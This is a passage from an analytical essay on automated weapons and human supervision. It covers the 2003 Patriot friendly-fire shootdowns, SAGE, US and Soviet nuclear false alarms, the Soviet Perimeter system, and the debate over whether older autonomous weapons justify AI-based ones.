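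Two days later, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the battery as destroyed, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* mentions only a radar. The Patriot crew had not fired, but a pilot may treat a radar lock as the start of an attack.

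After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce these "ghost tracks".

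The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters meant only to prepare the launchers when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Because they were, the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the predicted meeting point, the missile switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

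The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives a simpler account of this case, in which the system classified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley's version is more detailed, and he took part in the Army's later study of the shootings. If he is right, the missile's seeker selected the F/A-18 without the computer or the crew having done so, much as a TASM might have attacked a bystander.

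An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. The officer had not intended to fire, and he would have had only seconds to realise that he had done so and that the target was false. The standby procedure had also changed the meaning of his order, because "ready" became an instruction to fire when automatic mode was on.

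### Sorting out the faults

Classification failed differently in the two shootings. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The British board wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Operational tests had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but *Machine Failing*, citing Scharre, notes that nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. In the F/A-18 shooting, tighter criteria would have helped only if they had excluded the false track.

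IFF might have saved the Tornado. Ground crew had checked its equipment before the engines started, but the board of inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but its crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board of inquiry counted this as a contributory fault, though Mode 1 would not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

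The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no independent check because its communications were poor. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if it had had a wider picture of the airspace. The people who planned the Tornado's route home had not considered where the Patriots were. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, similar to the gunners' coastal strip of 1944.

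The last fault was the crew's trust in the system. The Tornado case is often cited as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the Ministry of Defence found that the Army's Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but waiting is the wrong response to a real missile. The officer in the F/A-18 case, by contrast, misunderstood what the system would do and did not mean to fire.

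### False alarms among 41,000 flights

Even a very accurate system can raise many false alarms if nearly everything it examines is friendly. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. Suppose the system detects all nine missiles and wrongly classifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Then

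false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

false share of all alarms = 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 31%

The system would correctly identify 99.99 percent of friendly flights, but nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew only the first figure would trust the system far too much.

The board's figures support both counts. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But this record covers only ballistic missiles. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), which reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, adds that Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. Those misses do not affect the 31 percent, because an undetected missile raises no alarm.

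The error rate is invented, and it assumes a more accurate system than it seems to, because about 60 Patriot batteries took part and several could observe the same flight. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and keeping false alarms to 4.1 would have required an error rate of one in 600,000. An error rate of one in 10,000 observations would have produced 246, or 96 percent of the total. The real number of observations was smaller, since no radar covered the whole region, but the board still put the possible number in the millions.

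Patriots fired in 11 engagements and shot down a friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18 percent. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent because it counts the F-16 incident as a twelfth engagement, although no Patriot fired then. Neither percentage measures false alarms, because a crew could reject a false track without leaving a public record.

The odds that an alarm is real also differ between types of threat. An aircraft would normally have to launch an anti-radiation missile, and by all accounts Iraq's air force never flew during the war. If so, every alarm for such a missile was false, however good the software. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not be certain of this in the first days of the war, but it was a strong reason to narrow the criteria beforehand.

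A supervisor reduces these errors only by distinguishing false alarms from real targets. If a crew rejected nine of every ten false alarms and approved every real target, the share of shots fired at false targets would fall from 31 percent to about 4 percent. If they approved whatever the computer reported, it would stay at 31 percent. Studying the same radar track again adds little, so to do better than the computer, the crew needs information it has not used, such as a flight schedule or a call from headquarters.

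### Why supervision may need more skill

After 1991, the Army reduced both the experience level of its Patriot crews and the training it gave them. Hawley argues that a more capable machine needs a more capable operator, which would make these reductions a mistake.

An operator working by hand has to follow each track, but a supervisor has little to do for long periods and must then take over within seconds. In the email that led to Hawley's study, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at staying alert when nothing happens, so a supervisor is slow to notice a problem and slower to understand it. Supervisors also get less practice at the tasks the machine has taken over.

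To intervene correctly, the operator must understand the air battle and how the software reaches its conclusions, so that he can recognise situations in which it will fail. Those situations are rare, which makes them hard to learn on duty or reproduce in a simulator. Patriot training before 2003 instead emphasised what the Army's own investigators called "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

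Hawley's warnings have some weight because he made them before the shootings. He described the likely problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But we can't use either shooting to compare supervisors with people doing the same job by hand. The *Vincennes* had an operator for every step, and its crew still misread correct data. *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts's study of air defence, includes both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot cases. The evidence for a general ranking of supervision and manual operation is weaker than the evidence for Hawley's claim that supervision needs a different and scarcer kind of skill.

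Hawley recommends longer and harder training, built around difficult cases, but he is unsure how much it can achieve and calls it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex system. He accepts the automatic mode because human operators could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. But he wants the Army to acknowledge that the system can be wrong, and crews to learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it more closely. He cites nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks as evidence that organisations can manage dangerous technology well, but he does not think Patriot units have reached that standard.

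### Can training and software fix it?

The Defense Science Board was more optimistic. It called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 "a substantial success" and thought new software, displays and training could give operators more control. Several faults had straightforward remedies. A software change corrected the clock, and the British recommended an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

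Hawley reports that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong, has added oversight of decisions to fire, and teaches crews how to question a classification. Trainees practise on incidents like those of 2003. These reforms address the complaint that the Army taught crews to trust Patriot blindly, but they do not give crews more time to decide.

*Machine Failing* doubts that better crews alone would have prevented the shootings, since the IFF failures left crews with little information and little time to overrule the computer. It traces the deeper problem to how the Pentagon buys software. Engineers set the requirements first and don't learn what operators need until the final tests, when changes are expensive. Hawley agrees about procurement. He recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and says the Army fielded it anyway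 because it had already spent the money.

Hawley and *Machine Failing* disagree about whether the accidents were avoidable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact quickly. *Machine Failing* accepts that the ghost track behind the F/A-18's loss was hard to foresee, but notes that operators and pilots already knew about most of the IFF faults. This view explains the Tornado's loss better, because testers had found the classification error and fixing it did not require a perfect supervisor.

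Later evidence suggests that the fixes have been slow and incomplete. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as scripted. Training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Around 2018, Defense News reported that Patriot's maker was planning the "first new look in decades" for the operators' visual controls. If that is accurate, the displays had looked basically the same for more than ten years after the Defense Science Board asked for changes.

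Patriot's role in two recent losses is uncertain. In August 2024 Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, according to a headline on DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"*. After Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that a Patriot was generally accepted to be responsible. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If they are right, the incident is not evidence about Patriot.

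The surest restraint on Patriot came after the F/A-18's loss in 2003, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Such rules give the decision to someone outside the battery, who may know which aircraft are friendly, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask permission. In Hawley's view, the 2003 rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept.

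## Computers in continental and nuclear defence: SAGE, missile warning and Perimeter

A mistake in the networks that watched for a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union could have started a nuclear war. Both countries still relied heavily on computers, because people could not combine reports from dozens of radars quickly enough by hand. Computers tracked aircraft, raised alarms and steered interceptors, while people decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Writers disagree about whether people also kept that decision in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union designed to retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders.

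### SAGE and the bombers

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the US Air Force's network for finding and intercepting Soviet bombers. Its first direction centre began work in 1958, and more than 20 eventually covered the United States and part of Canada. Each American centre had two IBM computers with tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, so one could take over if the other failed.

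Equipment at each radar site turned every echo into a distance and a bearing and sent the numbers to the centre by telephone line. The computer converted them into positions on a single map, where reports of the same aircraft from different radars fell at nearly the same point. It then compared each report with the predicted positions of known aircraft, much as Patriot's computer later did with its range gate. A search radar took about 12 seconds to turn once, and a bomber flying at 480 knots moves 1.6 nautical miles in that time, so its next echo should appear about that far along the track. When a report fell close to the prediction, the computer extended the track and corrected its speed and heading. Operators looked at the unmatched reports on their screens and could start a new track by pointing a light gun at one.

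Staff identified aircraft by comparing their tracks with the flight plans that airlines and air forces had filed. If nothing matched, an officer declared the track unknown, and fighters usually went up to look. There was normally time for this, because a bomber flying at 600 miles an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 200 miles.

If the track was hostile, the computer worked out which interceptors could reach it and where they would meet it. The M-9 director had made a similar calculation for anti-aircraft guns in 1944, but SAGE worked over hundreds of miles and with a choice of weapons. An officer picked one of the proposed interceptions, and the computer sent headings, heights and speeds to the fighter by radio. The F-106's autopilot could follow these instructions directly, leaving the pilot to supervise until the attack.

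The BOMARC missile entered service in 1959. It flew at more than twice the speed of sound, and the later version could reach about 400 miles. SAGE steered it by radio for most of the flight and could change its course if the target turned. For the last few miles, the missile's own radar seeker homed on an echo. Many BOMARCs carried nuclear warheads.

BOMARC was a semi-autonomous weapon because people decided before launch whether a track was hostile, whether a missile should attack it, and whether the missile could go. The president did not necessarily make the decision to release a nuclear warhead. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air-defence commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft under certain conditions, because a bomber might reach its target before they could contact him.

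SAGE never faced an attack. In large exercises in the early 1960s, bombers that flew low or jammed the radars often got through. SAGE was also useless against intercontinental missiles, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1957. The Air Force still kept it running until the early 1980s.

The navy's NTDS (Naval Tactical Data System) applied the same method on ships in 1961, using transistor computers small enough for a warship. At first, operators marked each radar echo by hand and the computer projected the track between readings. A radio link copied tracks from ship to ship, so a task force could share one picture and avoid sending two fighters after the same aircraft. The computer could rank threats and suggest weapons, but an officer made the decisions. Aegis kept this arrangement, along with the problem that two ships might give the same aircraft different track numbers.

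### How the United States watched for missiles

No American weapon could reliably stop a large ballistic missile attack, so the computers used to detect one gave warning but did not control interceptors. The warning was meant to let bombers take off before their bases were hit and to give the president time to decide what to do.

In 1980 Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes how the system used two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Satellites would first detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars should then detect the missile itself several minutes later. The sensors responded to different physical effects, so something that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive,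 and one launched from a submarine could take much less.

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, analysed all the data in a bunker in Colorado. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to two military command centres near Washington. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles.

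If something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. A possible threat led to a second conference with more senior officers, and a threat that persisted led to a third that included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about signals that might have been a threat. Only four led to a second conference, and no third conference had ever been held.

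One of the four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* seems to describe the same alarm, as a reported launch off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, later said it made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

### Four false warnings

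On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland gave a false warning of a missile attack. It had picked up echoes from the Moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent dozens more pulses. The computer probably matched the echo to a recent pulse, and the short apparent delay would have made the Moon appear to be within missile range.

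Thule was the first radar of its kind, and there were no working warning satellites, so NORAD had no second sensor to consult. By the usual account, officers doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The National Security Archive says that they quickly recognised the mistake, but does not say how long it took.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation used to test NORAD's computers. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. The National Security Archive calls this account a distortion, because the test software had reached the live displays in a way that NORAD could not reproduce. Ten fighters took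 off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The scare lasted six to eight minutes, according to different accounts.

The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting that 250 missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but the usual chronology puts that alarm in the morning, during working hours. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) links the calls to 3 June 1980,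 when an alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. Gates may have merged the two events.

Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed the June alarm from declassified documents. A screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. By one account, SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Two minutes after the first report, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start their engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. At 2:31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen then showed 200 submarine missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

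NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous, because the conference itself caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The officers ended the conference at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false report.

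To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. The error happened again on 6 June, while engineers were running the same equipment to find the fault.

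The chip explains most of what the screens showed, but perhaps not everything. Podvig points out that screens at one post briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and those at another showed six on 6 June, and that replacing zeros with twos would not produce either number. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American launch, then more, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that sunlight was the cause (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground. That night the sun, the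 missile fields and the satellite lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it is consistent with the Soviet Union's use, from the next year, of a backup satellite with a different viewing angle.

Petrov believed that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that he also distrusted the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving the satellite system's software, and the military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but in other accounts he telephoned his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles about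 15 minutes after launch, detected nothing unusual.

| Alarm | Cause | Time to resolve | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Echoes from the Moon | Short, but uncertain | Khrushchev's visit to New York, by the usual account |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack in the live system | About six to eight minutes | Radar sites saw no missiles |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | 32 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and the screens disagreed |
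| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Minutes for Petrov, about 15 for the radars | Too few missiles, then no radar detection |

### Human judgement or a second sensor?

Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. The two American alarms of 1979 and 1980 only partly support his claim, because the people involved relied on sensors that the fault had not affected. Hart and Goldwater list what convinced officers in June 1980: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the reported attack differed from post to post. A simple program could have checked the warning against the sensors and compared the reports at different posts within seconds.

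People were also slow to act on the evidence. SAC could see from the direct satellite data that no missiles had been launched, but it still had its crews start their engines. It did so again on 6 June, when NORAD knew its equipment might be producing false data, and kept the crews on alert for 13 minutes after the duty officers ended their conference. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person is following a checklist written for a surprise attack. Hart and Goldwater call SAC's first step prudent, because bombers had only minutes to escape and starting their engines did not send them to attack. Both points are reasonable, though it is harder to defend the 6 June alert as prudent. Afterwards the Air Force told SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct data, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

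The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) treats the failures as preventable and describes mostly technical remedies. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the format of its line checks, and added a display of its outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater deny that the alarms brought the country close to nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This is compatible with Hart and Goldwater's view if "reactions" means sending up aircraft.

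Independent sensors help because they seldom fail at the same moment. If each of the 147 possible threats took ten minutes to resolve, together they took up 1,470 of the roughly 788,000 minutes in those 18 months. A computer fault at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 540 chance of coinciding with a suspicious signal. But the chance could be much higher in a crisis, when both sides move forces and hold exercises. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

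Petrov's case is better evidence for human judgement, because he had to assess the alarm before the radars could help. Invented numbers can illustrate how much each kind of evidence might have contributed. Suppose he first thought a false alarm ten times as likely as an attack. If one real attack in 100 would begin with just five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that number, the small number raises the odds in favour of a false alarm to 500 to 1. If the radars would detect 19 of every 20 real attacks, the fact that they detected nothing raises the odds to 10,000 to 1.

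On these numbers, Petrov's reasoning counted for more than the radars. But his reasoning depended on his belief about American plans, and American planners had been preparing options for limited nuclear strikes since 1974. A second sensor would have been useful whether or not he was right about those plans.

Petrov was not the only barrier to a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, explains that the Soviet leader could order a launch only after a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radar confirmation. Officers could also create the signal manually for a first strike, but only if both the leader and the defence minister ordered it. The satellite alarm may have gone automatically to the General Staff whatever Petrov did. Podvig therefore doubts that Petrov averted a war, but Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear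 command, thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if told of an attack. Petrov clearly reduced the danger, but nobody can know by how much.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared a strike by a few missiles, though Petrov thought one implausible. Such a strike could kill the leaders in Moscow and cut their communications before they ordered retaliation, leaving thousands of warheads intact but unusable. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to get the launch order through. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to the journalist David Hoffman's article in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect the system.

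Perimeter was largely dormant in normal times, and the leadership had to activate it, probably in a crisis or after an early warning. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using instruments that measured ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. If it found them, it checked whether the General Staff's communications still worked. According to Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), if the links worked and no further sign of attack came for a certain time, the system shut itself down on the assumption that commanders had survived.

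If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, each rocket would broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on receiving the signal, even if their crews did nothing. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too.

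An early test seems to have shown that the last steps worked. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The first was presumably a command rocket and the second a missile that launched on its command.

### Was a person in control?

In the same article, Blair wrote that Perimeter allowed thousands of warheads to be launched "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. Many later accounts use the same word, including one by The Moscow Times (2020). According to The Independent, the specialists whom the New York Times consulted in 1993 thought Blair's theory unlikely but not impossible.

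More detailed accounts of Perimeter include a human decision. Hoffman calls the system "partially automatic" and describes a handful of duty officers who might have to decide whether to retaliate. The National Security Archive mentions a few people in a bunker and reports that Blair was uneasy about leaving the order to so few people with so much automation, which implies that he also thought people gave the order. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button.

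These accounts can mostly be reconciled, because "automatically" may describe how missiles obeyed the command rockets without their crews, rather than the decision to launch those rockets. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that the original plan was fully automatic, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless someone sent an order to stop within a set period. The military later rejected this design, partly because the stop order might not get through, and "by all indications" never deployed it.

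Perimeter therefore probably included a human step, but several of the accounts that support this rely on the same source, Yarynich. He gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, was a source for both Hoffman and Thompson, and wrote works that the chapter cites. He knew the system well and had no obvious reason to invent the bunker crew, but no Soviet document that would settle the question seems to be public.

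It is also unclear how much the crew could have done to prevent a false launch. They would have known that Perimeter was active, that its instruments had detected explosions and that nobody at headquarters was answering. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they might have had no other way to find out what had happened. A crew member could refuse to launch out of conscience, which a computer would not do, but that is different from spotting an error. The best protection against a false launch may have been that several unlikely conditions had to be met at once.

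### The case that it made war less likely

Yarynich and another former Soviet official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning and fears losing the power to retaliate has a reason to launch at once. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and Perimeter would stand down. Thompson notes that explosions at home are far easier to confirm than distant launches.

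Suppose that *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *C* is the harm done by launching at a false alarm, and *L* is the extra harm, as the leader sees it, of waiting when the attack is real. He will launch early if

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If he considers the two harms equal, he launches once he thinks an attack is more likely than not. If a dependable second chance to retaliate cuts *L* to a tenth of *C*, he must be more than 91 percent sure. The argument works only if the leader trusts the system. It also leaves out the risk that Perimeter itself makes a mistake, for example after an accidental nuclear explosion that also destroyed communications.

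The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich told Hoffman that this was "utter stupidity", since a retaliatory system could deter only an adversary who knew about it. Thompson found that even former senior American officials had never heard of Perimeter. An American planner who didn't know about it might have thought that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation.

Thompson writes that Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it, and because they wanted it partly to deter themselves, which required only their own leaders to know about it. The second reason only partly answers Yarynich's objection, because telling the Americans would not have made Perimeter less reassuring in Moscow. The claim that the system restrained Soviet leaders also comes from people connected with it, who made the claim long afterwards,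 and there is no known case of a Soviet leader delaying a launch because of it. Still, Perimeter could plausibly have had that effect in a crisis.

Perimeter apparently still exists. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of Russia's missile forces, who said it was working and had been improved. He added that it could launch only missiles that survived the first attack.

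## What the old weapons prove about new ones: the argument from precedent

People who disagree about how to govern autonomous weapons often cite the same older weapons. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, argues that their record shows armed forces can use such weapons safely and lawfully. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, argue that air defences have made weak human control seem normal. The fate of the TASM and LOCAAS suggests a more hopeful argument, that states can do without autonomy where it is too dangerous.

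### The argument from continuity

Work does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. American forces have used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades.
2. These weapons have proved effective, reliable and safe.
3. New weapons that use AI resemble them in what matters, or improve on them.
4. Existing law and careful practice are therefore enough to govern the new weapons.

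The figure of eight decades depends on counting homing weapons. Fido entered combat in May 1943, almost 78 years before Work's paper, but Work classes it as semi-autonomous. The oldest weapon he calls autonomous is the CAPTOR mine of 1979, so the record for autonomous weapons is 42 years. He first calls the weapons "effective, reliable, and safe" after listing homing missiles, guided bombs and other munitions sent against targets that people had selected. In his conclusion, he extends the same praise to every weapon with autonomous functions, even though he writes earlier in the paper that weapons which choose their own targets carry a higher risk of unintended engagements.

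Work could reply that the difference matters little. In his view, a weapon is under sufficient human judgment if its choice of target is part of a sequence that began with a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Fido and CAPTOR both meet that test. But the reply doesn't make Fido's record relevant to CAPTOR. Fido homed on a submarine that the crew launching it had already found, so its record is evidence that a machine can steer well but very little evidence of how well one can choose a target. Counting land mines would give a much longer record of machines that attack without a human choice of target, but mines have not been safe for civilians.

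The claim of safety is weakest for the weapons that chose their own targets without supervision. No one fired CAPTOR or the TASM in combat, and LOCAAS never entered service, so none of them could have hit a bystander in war. A clean record of this kind is almost no evidence. If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without an error, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below

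1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which for large *n* is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The three successful free flights of the powered LOCAAS belong in the second row, and even that is generous, because they took place on a test range and not among ordinary traffic.

The supervised weapons do have a combat record, and it is mixed. Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements in 2003. Work describes Patriot's automatic mode but does not mention these shootdowns. Phalanx guns hit friendly ships or aircraft three times, twice in exercises, before one clearly destroyed a hostile anti-ship missile.

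He has a better defence of the word "safe", which is to compare guided weapons with what came before them. Half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their targets. If the misses followed a bell curve in every direction, the number of bombs needed for an even chance that at least one lands within *r* feet of the target is

(3,300 ÷ *r*)²

For a distance of 100 feet, that is 1,089 bombs, nearly all of which land on something else. One guided bomb that typically misses by 30 feet is enough. This accuracy has spared a great many civilians, and anyone who wants to restrict guided weapons has to take that into account. But accuracy measures only how close a weapon lands to a point that a person chose.

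Work also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan, which found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible. People made most of those mistakes, which is a fair reason not to assume that human judgement is the safe option. But people also made nearly all the identifications in that war, so the finding doesn't show that machines would have done better.

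### Are the new weapons alike in what matters?

CAPTOR, the TASM, Phalanx and Patriot all attacked machines. A submarine that sounds like a Soviet attack submarine is a warship whatever its crew are doing. People are different, because the law protects a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, and a farmer with a rifle may be a civilian. A sensor could recognise armed men perfectly and still not distinguish those it was lawful to attack, so the record of the older weapons offers almost no support for new ones that target people. It offers more support for those that target only tanks, as some do.

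The older weapons also mostly operated in places with few civilians. Suppose a commander will accept a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong object. If there are four bystanders in the search area, about as many as in the earlier example of a TASM fired on a half-hour-old report, the weapon must mistake no more than one bystander in 400 for a target. In a town with 5,000 vehicles, the limit is one in 500,000. To be 95 percent confident that the weapon met these limits, testers would need about 1,200 error-free trials in the first case and 1.5 million in the second. A commander can therefore infer little from success at sea about how a weapon will behave in a town, even if the seeker works equally well in both.

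The way machines recognise targets has also changed, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) stresses in a 2026 policy paper urging Congress to act. Engineers wrote the rules that Aegis and Patriot follow, but a modern neural network develops its own rules from examples, and engineers cannot simply read them. Such a system can fail without warning when its surroundings differ from the examples. ARI's best illustration is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in images. It was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use over Ukraine until its developers added pictures from there. Enemies can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking pieces of tape on the sign.

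ARI probably draws the contrast too sharply. It calls the behaviour of the older systems "in principle, fully specifiable", but in practice their owners often failed to predict it. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts's study of air defence, Patriot uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle. Its rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the war in Iraq, much as Maven's examples were wrong for Ukraine. The difference is clearest after a failure. When a Patriot missed the Scud at Dhahran, engineers could trace the fault to one piece of arithmetic and correct it. A trained network may have no single fault to find, so engineers have to retrain it and test it again.

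If armed forces were repeatedly surprised by software they could inspect, they have less reason to trust software they can't. This weakens the argument from continuity more than ARI's sharper contrast does. Work warns commanders about the "brittleness" of current AI, but he expects AI to make weapons more discriminate overall. His forecast may prove right, but the eight decades of precedent do not support it.

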